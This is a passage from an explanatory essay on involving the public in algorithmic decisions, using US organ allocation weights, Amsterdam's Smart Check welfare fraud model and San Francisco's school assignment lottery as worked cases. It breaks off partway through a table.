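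The welfare office could do the same. Suppose its residents agree that honest applicants should face similar risks in both groups, and an analyst turns this into a rule that the groups' false positive rates may differ by at most five percentage points. At the next meeting, the analyst shows them a model that meets the rule by wrongly investigating 120 people in group b instead of 40, without helping group a. The residents could reply that they had wanted fewer wrongful investigations, and ask for a second constraint that forbids an increase in either group. If the analyst had shown them only that the gap falls from 15 points to 5, they would probably have approved the model.

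## What happened when public priorities informed the weights for organ allocation?

The welfare office is a made-up example, but the US transplant system has asked people for their priorities and turned the answers into numbers. Donors supply far fewer organs than patients need. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules on who is offered an organ first, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), supervises it.

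### How the score ranks candidates

OPTN used to sort lung candidates into classes, and everyone in a higher class came before everyone in a lower one. A very sick patient just outside a circle around the donor's hospital could lose to a healthier patient just inside it. In 2023 OPTN replaced the classes with a composite allocation score, which adds up points for everything that counts:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

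The rating r scores a candidate from 0 to 1 on one attribute, and the weight w is the number of points a rating of 1 earns. The weights add up to 100. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights. A candidate could earn up to 25 points for being unlikely to survive a year without a transplant, 25 for being likely to survive five years after one, 20 for being under 18, 5 for having donated an organ, 15 for biology that makes a compatible donor hard to find, and 10 for being near the donor's hospital. The points for biology cover blood type, height (a short person needs small lungs) and antibodies that would attack many donors' organs.

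This is a scoring rule and not a fairness constraint, because it doesn't limit the difference between groups' chances of a transplant, such as children's and adults'. But the weights determine how much priority each kind of candidate gets. Suppose Maria and Tom are waiting for the same lungs and differ only in urgency and distance. Maria is sicker, so her urgency rating is 0.3 higher, which gives her a lead of 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points. Tom's hospital is closer, so his nearness rating is 0.6 higher, but that is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and Maria gets the offer. If the weight on nearness were 15, Tom's advantage would be worth 9 points and he would get the offer instead.

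### Turning comparisons into weights

Medical data can show how long a patient is likely to survive, but not how many points expected survival should earn compared with being a child. OPTN asked the transplant community that question using the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

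Suppose A is medical urgency, B is priority for children and C is nearness. A participant rates A over B by 3, A over C by 5 and B over C by 2. Each answer also fixes its reverse, so B over A is 1/3. A common way to calculate the weights is to take the geometric mean of each row, which here is the cube root of the product of its three numbers, and divide it by the sum of the three means:

| | A | B | C | Geometric mean | Weight |
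|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent. If A is three times as important as B, and B is twice as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C, but the participant said five. The weights are a compromise, with ratios of about 2.8 for A to B, 5.3 for A to C and 1.9 for B to C. The geometric mean minimises the squared differences between logarithms, so one odd answer has more influence than it would under Conitzer and colleagues' rule, which minimises the absolute differences.

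The number of comparisons grows quickly. Six attributes need 15 and eight need 28.

### The lung exercise of 2020

OPTN first used the method for lungs, and *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results. Of the 196 participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were in a patient category, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives. Those who finished in one session took eight minutes on average.

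All the groups ranked children in the top half, but they disagreed about much of the rest. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover donated organs and arrange their transport, gave first place to people who had once donated an organ, while every other group ranked them last or next to last. Only the hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first.

When every participant counted equally, hospital professionals had 44% of the vote, which tilted the result towards them. Alcorn therefore also published a version that gave each of six groups the same influence, cutting the professionals' share to 17%. In that version, urgency came third, behind children and survival after a transplant.

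The table compares these weights with those of the committee designing the score, which was made up of lung specialists and patients' representatives, and with the weights OPTN later used. The first column shows the weights implicit in the old classes, estimated from past matches. All figures are percentages.

| | Old classes | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 (groups equal) | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
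|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Children | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 10 (probably 19) | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Prior living donors | – | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Nearness | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The 81% for nearness comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. At more realistic distances, nearness counted for far less, though still for more than anything else. The committee's column adds up to only 91%, probably because the figure for biology is wrong. Alcorn reports that the committee gave 54% of the weight to equity and 46% to utility, and the column matches those totals if biology received 19%.

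With that correction, the weights adopted in 2023 are a little closer to the community's than to the committee's own. The six differences add up to 24 points for the community's weights and 32 for the committee's. This doesn't prove that the exercise changed the outcome, because the committee also had to consider simulations and legal requirements.

The balance between urgency and survival is better evidence that public input influenced the score. The previous formula for ranking lung candidates gave two thirds of its weight to urgency and one third to survival after a transplant. Every group gave survival more weight than that, from 44% among hospital professionals to 64% among the general public, and the 2023 score weights the two equally. Some participants also objected that one year of survival was too short a test of a transplant's success, and the new score uses five-year survival instead.

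### The kidney exercise of 2022

The kidney exercise drew more than twice as many people. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, counted 431 participants:

| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% |
| Patients | 10% |
| Organ procurement professionals | 8% |
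| Tissue-typing laboratory professionals | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% |

The patients' share had fallen so far that only about 43 took part, compared with 61 in the lung exercise. About four participants were members of the general public. Larkin warned that the exercise was not a public opinion survey, and its result is more accurately described as the priorities of transplant professionals and some patients.

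Larkin, too, published a version that gave the six groups equal influence, so one member of the public counted for as much as roughly 65 hospital professionals. The welfare office faced the same choice between counting people and counting groups, but Larkin's public group had just four members, and giving the groups equal weight can't make those four representative of the public.

The choice probably mattered less than the ratio of 65 to 1 suggests, because the groups broadly agreed. Averaged across groups, medical urgency ranked first and nearness last. Procurement professionals were among the exceptions, giving children 11.5% of the weight, compared with 16.5% among all participants, and giving nearness more weight than others did, according to a meeting summary by OPTN (2022). If their share of the vote had been 17% instead of 8% and everyone else's average had stayed the same, the overall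 weight for children would have fallen only to about 16%.

#### Different values or different understanding

Patients and the general public put more weight than other groups on people who had donated a kidney, and less on medical urgency. OPTN (2022) records that the Kidney Committee's vice chair wondered whether these groups had misunderstood "medical urgency". Most kidney patients can survive on dialysis, so the term covers only candidates who are losing access to it. Another committee member suggested that patients favored past donors because they were thinking of their own donors, who might need a kidney one day.

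Both explanations are plausible. Participants saw the words "no dialysis access" beside the term, but not everybody read the descriptions as intended. One person favoured a nearby candidate over a child partly because the child was now over 18, and OPTN had to clarify what "a very nearby candidate" meant four days after the exercise opened. However, several participants gave a clear moral reason for putting donors first: donors had given up their spare kidney for somebody else, and hospitals had promised them priority.

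OPTN's Patient Affairs Committee discussed the results in March 2022. One member thought the public had favoured children, past donors and long waits because these were easier to understand than clinical attributes. Members then debated whether a past donor should come before a child and whether dialysis makes urgency less important. At the end, they asked to repeat the exercise because they believed their rankings would change (OPTN, 2022). They also pointed out that their committee did not represent people on the kidney waiting list. Their request is a good argument for holding the discussion before people fill in the matrix, at least when the attributes are technical.

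### What the committees did with the kidney figures

Staff told the joint kidney and pancreas workgroup that the results were a starting point and would not translate directly into weights (OPTN, 2022). A week later, the workgroup received a draft that sorted ten attributes into three tiers (OPTN, 2022). The draft gave weights of 15% each to urgency, children and past donors; 10% each to blood type, antibodies and waiting time; and 5% each to the other four, including nearness.

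These tiers preserved the order of people's priorities but lost most of the information about how strong they were. For example, the procurement professionals had given urgency a weight of 25.1% and past donors 16.5%, but the two were equal in the draft. Participants had made 28 comparisons on a nine-point scale, but a simple ranking could have produced the same tiers.

The workgroup then cut the weight of blood type to 5%, because a separate rule would continue to reserve some kidneys for certain blood types. It also raised the weight of nearness to 10% to match the Kidney Committee's own answers. This gave nearness, which the community had ranked last, the same weight as waiting time. The committee had some reason for the increase, since transplant staff had complained about long-distance offers after an earlier policy change, but it was following its own judgement on the point where the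 community's was clearest.

Larkin and White (2022) acknowledged this discretion in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, writing that the committees were using the exercise as a guide and not to prescribe weights "rigidly". The workgroup asked for simulations of five policies, including current policy, one that stayed close to the combined answers of the community and the committee, and one that raised the weight on nearness to 30%.

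#### From weights to targets

After the first simulations, the Kidney Committee changed its approach. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes how the committee worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to specify the results it wanted and search for weights that would deliver them. The goals included fewer deaths on the waiting list and smaller differences in transplant rates between races, sexes and regions. The committee also set limits, such as requiring that children receive at least as many transplants as under current policy.

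These goals come much closer to fairness constraints than the weights do. A difference in transplant rates between races is a fairness metric, and a minimum number of transplants for children is a constraint on one group's outcome. But OPTN had asked participants in the 2022 exercise only which attributes should count for more, so they had no chance to say which gaps between groups should be as small as possible or which groups should be guaranteed their current share.

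The search produced four candidate policies, with weights far from those of April 2022:

| | Workgroup's draft, April 2022 | Optimised policies |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | 10% | 40% |
| Children | 15% | 10% |
| Urgency | 15% | 9.6% |
| Prior living donors | 15% | 9.6% |
| Blood type | 5% | 9.3% |
| Nearness | 10% | 5.9–7.9% |
| Matching long-lasting kidneys to long-lived patients | 5% | 4.2–6.4% |
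| Waiting time | 10% | 3.9–5.1% |
| Need for a kidney after another transplant | 5% | 3.2% |
| Tissue matching | 5% | 1–3% |

The 40% weight for antibodies departs less from what people asked for than it seems to, because a weight's effect depends on its rating scale. The first simulations had shown fewer transplants for patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor, so the committee adopted a steeper scale. On this scale, the rating rises sharply only for candidates who are incompatible with more than 99.9% of donors, which means that most candidates with antibodies gain little from the large weight.

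The exercise itself has the same problem. OPTN told participants to compare extremes, such as a patient who is extremely hard to match and one who is a short drive from the donor's hospital. Their answers can help set the maximum points on each scale. But most candidates fall between the extremes, and experts drew the curves that determine how many points those candidates get.

In September 2023, OPTN's board gave the kidney project the new goals of wasting fewer kidneys, offering fewer out of order and considering a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2024) still describes the exercise as having helped to determine the weights. In January 2025 the score was still unfinished. The committee was waiting for further modelling and asking the public about changes such as a steeper penalty for distance and points for being likely to accept an offer.

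### The emergency change to the lung score

HRSA raised a concern about the lung score in October 2025, more than two years after it came into use. The agency's preliminary analysis showed that the score's introduction had coincided with a rise in lungs allocated "out of sequence". An organ is allocated out of sequence when someone receives it ahead of candidates with higher scores, for example because a procurement organisation fears it will spoil before anyone at the top of the list accepts it. If this happens often, the published weights no longer determine who gets a transplant.

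On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of nearness from 10% to 15%. It offset the increase by multiplying every other weight by 85/90, so the 20 points for children became 18.9. The public had no opportunity to comment before the vote, and the change took effect on 7 May 2026.

Because the cut was proportional, urgency and childhood keep the same weight relative to each other, but both count for less relative to distance. Maria's advantage over Tom shrinks from 7.5 points to 7.1, his advantage over her grows from 6 to 9, and he now gets the lungs. Distance also came to outweigh biology, although the community had given biology nearly twice as much weight as distance in 2020. The board also replaced the two old distance scales with a single one, which directors of lung programmes in California and Washington described as steeper.

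#### The case for the change

HRSA expects the change to shorten the distances lungs travel, simplify logistics and improve compliance with the ranking. Shorter distances are a reasonable expectation, given the simulations for pancreases reported in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*. The median distance was higher than under current policy when nearness had a weight of 10%, and lower when it had a weight of 30%.

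It is less certain that shorter distances will keep allocation in sequence, and HRSA concedes that the change will not fully solve the problem. The evidence that the composite score causes out-of-sequence allocation is a correlation in time. The score can't be the only cause, because the board had told the Kidney Committee to reduce out-of-sequence allocation in 2023, when kidney allocation still used the old classes. A laboratory director who commented on the proposal also said that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs seemed to have fallen significantly before the board approved the policy.

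The board could also have pointed to people who had predicted trouble. At their meeting in March 2022, procurement professionals warned that a comparison exercise could hardly capture the practical difficulty of moving organs. One said that favouring distant candidates would mean more hours on ice, worse results and possibly more wasted organs. These professionals did the work themselves, and they made up 8% of the participants. A low weight for nearness may partly reflect gaps in the other participants' knowledge of transport.

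One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, first criticised the change but later came to support it. Sinha noted that more candidates now seemed to be in hospital by the time of their transplant, and argued that a score with less emphasis on extreme illness would give hospitals less reason to wait until patients were that sick. Sinha suggested that deaths on the waiting list might rise at first, but more people could live longer overall. The argument is serious, though Sinha presented it as a possibility and not as a measured effect.

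#### The objections

According to the public comments, OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change. Seventeen lung patient organisations signed a letter against it in April 2026. They objected that the board had given no clinical reason for overruling the committee and no evidence of an emergency. They also said initial modelling had suggested more deaths among high-risk candidates on the waiting list, and that the board was relying on detecting problems after they occurred.

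Other commenters worried about particular groups. The Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network represents people with a rare disease that can destroy the lungs and causes severe bleeding. Many need transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies against most donors. They lose little directly, since the maximum for antibodies fell only from 5 points to 4.7. The increase in points for being near the donor is likely to hurt them more, because patients with very few compatible donors often have to accept one far away. The laboratory director had seen no modelling of the effect on these patients.

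Many of the comments repeat the same template letter, so their number is a poor measure of how widespread the opposition is. The complaint about procedure also came from LifeLink of Florida, an organisation that recovers organs and has no obvious stake in a lower weight for nearness. In a July 2026 comment on HRSA's proposal, LifeLink accepted that the board had the authority to decide, but asked it to acknowledge the committee's recommendation, explain why it had departed from it and say how it would watch for unintended harm. These requests correspond to publicity, relevant reasons and openness to revision, three of the four conditions that Wong borrows from Daniels and Sabin.

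The 2020 exercise did not bind the board, so changing the weights broke no promise to the participants. A new problem can also be a good reason to revisit old priorities. But the board could have asked the same groups whether fewer out-of-sequence offers would be worth 5 more points for nearness, and who should give up those points. Instead, it used a proportional cut to decide who would give them up.

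HRSA collected comments until July 2026, while the new weights were already in use to allocate lungs. Late that month, HRSA still described the change on its website as a proposal in the formal policy process.

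## What happened when Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a risk model?

The imaginary welfare office has a real counterpart in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to select benefit applications for investigation. The city began consulting benefit recipients in autumn 2021 and abandoned the model in November 2023 after a trial on real applicants. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

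The city had good reason to be careful. The national tax authority had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### The model and the officials' definition of fairness

Before Smart Check, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the money.

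Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The designers left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical companion to the story, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two problems with these data. Staff had used their own judgement to label cases "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases also had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

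For their definition of fairness, officials chose an equal "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group:

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the group's base rate and FPR is its false positive rate. The officials reasoned that wrongful investigations are harmful and that every group should bear the same burden from them. They considered comparing the share of flags that were mistaken, but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

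### What the Participation Council changed

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare policy. Its 15 members included benefit recipients and people from organisations that represent them. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after work on it began, and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the members asked the city to stop the experiment.

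Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as risk factors. They also thought the city was using a disproportionate amount of personal data, and they objected to it using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first objection, the developers removed age from the model and reduced the number of variables. The members therefore had some influence over the design, but the changes did not guarantee equal treatment of age groups, because other variables can be correlated with age.

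The second objection was a reason to have no model at all. The members' letter argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's own figures suggest that problems of any kind were uncommon, including the honest mistakes it was also looking for. If caseworkers flagged 7% of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing, then they confirmed a problem for at most about 3.5% of people. The developers responded by taking more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, which did not answer the complaint that they should not use it for this purpose.

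The city went ahead with the project. The Participation Council could only advise, under a city ordinance (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015). The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council's members would ever have supported it, because they feared another scandal.

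### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen metric, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, as figures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model show:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
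| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistaken flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. On the fourth, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, so an official who cared most about reliable flags could have called the model biased against the Dutch.

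The choice between the second and third rows also matters. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had achieved the equality it wanted by lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. This is because the officials' definition divides the number of wrongful flags by everyone in a group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation. A recipient who heard "equal burden" might have expected equal risks for honest people.

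In the test, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts ran the same test on their caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

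The developers tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases involving people with a Western nationality and to unproblematic cases involving people with a non-Western nationality, and less weight to the other two kinds.

Suppose 1,000 past cases include 600 people with a Western nationality, half of them investigation-worthy, and 400 with a non-Western nationality, 65% of them investigation-worthy. A common version of the technique would set these weights:

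| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 1.12 | 336 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.88 | 264 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 0.86 | 224 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 1.26 | 176 |

The model now learns from data in which 56% of each group is investigation-worthy, so it is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. This corrects a distortion if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, but hides the difference if it was real. Unlike a fairness constraint, reweighting also sets no limit on the gap that remains, so the developers had to test the new model to measure it.

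In that test, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken also grew. A more accurate model could have reduced both this difference and the one in how often each group was wrongly flagged, although reweighting alone was unlikely to do so. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off between the two when it calls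 it mathematically guaranteed.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, advised the city informally. He warned officials that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, and that correcting this may leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. Unfairness becomes harder to detect as the subgroups get smaller.

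### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on real applicants between April and August 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision about the benefit.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not examined.

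According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations rose, and the model's flags were hardly more likely to be justified than the caseworkers' flags had been. But Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that false positives fell. The city could not compare the two methods directly because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

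Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is plausible given the training data. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and nothing else differed. An application scoring 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Lighthouse Reports discusses the gaps without confidence intervals. As a rough illustration, suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. A gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. With 160 men and 195 women wrongly flagged, it would appear only about 4% of the time. The city also compared several groups, which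 made it more likely that at least one gap would arise by chance.

Another possible cause is the labels, because city staff decided which flags had been mistakes. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrongful, and the model would appear biased against the Dutch. The caseworkers' errors had shown the same pattern, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

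Privacy law prevented the journalists from inspecting individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, some numbers changed by more than rounding could explain, but the overall findings stayed the same.

### Back to the caseworkers

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

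De Koning and others on the project had wanted about another year to improve the model. Bodaar later said the city had perhaps been wrong to start with such a complicated system and that it would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own test had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this decision also had consequences for fairness. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it had never tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

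Berkers and Chen have a good case for correcting the caseworkers' bias, but a weaker one for keeping the model, because the pilot gave little reason to think it was fairer or much better at finding errors. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the members had always considered the old process discriminatory.

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, thought elected politicians had been left out. They heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and she felt the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval. She worried that the project's many protocols had obscured political questions, including what counts as bias. The officials' choice of metric was one of these questions. Applicants and councillors could both have debated whether "equal burden" should mean equal shares of a whole group or equal risks for honest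 people.

Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as "crucial" to the project and notes that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The Participation Council clearly influenced the choice of variables, but its influence on the decision to stop is unclear. Its members had asked for the experiment to end 20 months earlier, partly for reasons that would have applied even to a perfectly unbiased model. The alderman stopped it only after the pilot, and the city might well have continued despite their objections if the pilot had gone well.

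Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness, told the journalists that such systems work only when people support them. Officials chose the fairness constraint for Smart Check, so the pilot did not test whether letting recipients choose it would have produced that support. A different choice would not have been enough to rescue the pilot. The model failed to deliver the equality officials had asked for, and a metric chosen by recipients would have depended on the same data and the same investigators' judgements.

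### Later findings and a new advisory council

Weerts (2026) reviewed the research literature and interviewed 14 data professionals for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concluded that metrics and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. What happens to people after an algorithm selects them also matters, as does whether they can get a wrong decision corrected in time. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts added that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience fits this, since the reweighted model passed its tests and the new gaps appeared only when it scored real applicants.

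The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check.

A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor to the Participation Council, with six to twelve members appointed by the city's executive. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the ordinance justifies as giving other people a turn. When the executive asks for advice, the new body has six weeks to respond and may extend this once by up to four weeks. The executive must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time, though it may still reject it, and may ignore advice that arrives later. The Participation Council had spent about six months on Smart Check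 before it broke off contact with the developers.

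## What do people ask for that a constraint cannot express?

Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop its experiment, a request that no fairness constraint could have met. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) describes a similar mismatch in San Francisco, where an algorithm assigns children to public schools. The district asks every family what they want, but it can only process a ranking of existing schools.

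### Ranking schools in San Francisco

Since 2011, the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) has let families rank as many of its elementary schools as they like, out of 72 at the time of the study. Some children have priority at a school, for example because a sibling goes there or because they live in an area with low test scores. A lottery breaks ties. The district appears to match children to seats by a method called top trading cycles:

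1. Every child points to the school they rank highest among those with seats left, and every school points to the child with the highest priority there.
2. Wherever the pointers form a loop, each child in it gets a seat at the school they point to and leaves the process.
3. The remaining children and schools point again, until no child or no seat is left.

Suppose Ana has the highest priority at her local school but prefers one across town. Ben has the highest priority at that school but prefers Ana's local school. They form a loop and in effect swap seats. At the end, no child could move to a school they ranked higher without another child moving to one they ranked lower.

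The value of this guarantee depends on how well the lists reflect what families need. Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind the system: that each family has fixed preferences over the available schools, that these preferences contain everything relevant about its needs, and that combining all families' preferences shows what is best for the group. Challenging the third assumption resembles objecting that aggregation is not democracy, but the first two would be a problem even if only one family applied.

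Every family could submit a list, but some had much less say than others. Making a good list took time because parents had to tour schools and search disorganised websites. Parents also relied on their friends, and white, well-off parents said their circle favoured the same few schools. A family without a car might leave a good school off its list because no school bus went there, and the algorithm would treat that family as if it disliked the school. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council added that Black students still faced racism in racially diverse classrooms, so a seat at the same school did not benefit every child equally.

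For a fuller study, *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 Reddit posts and examined the applications of 4,594 kindergartners. They found strategic behaviour, distrust and considerable stress. But the 12 parents who described their background all lived in households with a university degree, only one reported a low income, and none identified as Black. The interviews therefore show that the process was hard even for educated parents. The claim that it was harder for other parents depends more on the advisory council's account and on earlier research.

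### The demand for better schools nearby

The advisory council wanted the district to create high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources and to protect local children's access to them. A parent who agreed could not express this by ranking schools. The algorithm would count her as satisfied if she ranked the weak local school first and her child got in, and as willing to travel if she ranked a distant school first. The district might notice that few people wanted the local school, but it could as easily close the school as improve it.

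A fairness constraint on the algorithm would not have helped. Suppose the district had required that equal shares of every racial group get their first choice. Giving every child their first choice would have met that requirement, but according to Robertson and Salehi, schools would still have been heavily segregated. Similarly, most children who used the priority for areas with low test scores got their first choice, yet many still enrolled in under-served schools.

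Robertson and Salehi propose letting families weight features such as distance and language programmes, asking them about the order of priorities, and holding public discussions. Weighting features might take families less research than ranking 72 schools, but only the public discussions would let a parent ask for a better school.

### What became of the system

The school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system because schools had become less diverse and parents found the process unpredictable. In 2020 it approved a plan that would limit choice to zones, but the district never implemented it. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) reports that staff had found diversity hard to change through assignment rules alone. It also describes 2020 workshops in the Bayview, a neighbourhood in the city's southeast, where families said the rules would matter far less if every school were good. The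 algorithm cannot distinguish families who apply elsewhere out of preference from those trying to leave a neglected school, though one board member observed that the reason differs by neighbourhood.

On 13 October 2026, San Francisco's school board voted 5–2 to replace the lottery with a guaranteed place at a school near home. Families will still be able to apply for some citywide programmes, such as language immersion. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that the board rejected an alternative that would also have let families apply to other schools with free seats. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said the alternative would meet their needs, and 48% said the same of the plan the board chose. Parents warned that less choice could hurt poorer families and the southeastern neighbourhoods. Supporters on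 the board replied that open choice rewards families who have the time to use it, and that the lottery lets some children escape their schools without fixing those schools.

Both sides were arguing about the parents whom the old system served worst, and the survey percentages do not show what those parents wanted. The new plan meets half of the advisory council's demand by guaranteeing local access. The other half depends on money, which SFUSD (2026) promises to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved. But the board will not take its final vote until April 2027, and the 2011 system will stay in use until the new one starts with children who enrol for 2028–29.

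Assignment rules still affect how segregated schools are. *School choice in San Francisco* (2026), by the economist Alvin Roth, reproduces the abstract of a November 2026 study by Lo and colleagues, who worked with the district from 2019. In their simulations, several policies, including zones with reserved seats, reduced segregation, but each gave up some choice, proximity or predictability. Better rules could therefore have mixed children more evenly among the existing schools, but could not have improved those schools.

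### Changing what surrounds the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that the impossibility results bind only because researchers confine fairness to a single decision. In Green's view, the results create a serious dilemma when an oppressed group more often has the attribute that counts against people and policy punishes people who have it. Green proposes a reform for each condition. The "relational response" reduces the inequalities that give groups different base rates before anyone makes a decision. The "structural response" reduces the harm that an unfavorable decision causes.

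The imaginary welfare office could try both. Suppose half of group a's applications contain serious errors because many of its members struggle with the language of the form, and the office starts to offer translations. If the model's positive predictive value and true positive rate stay at 80%, the identity behind Chouldechova's proof gives these results:

| Group a's base rate | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Gap with group b |
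|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (before) | 100 of 500 | 20% | 15 points |
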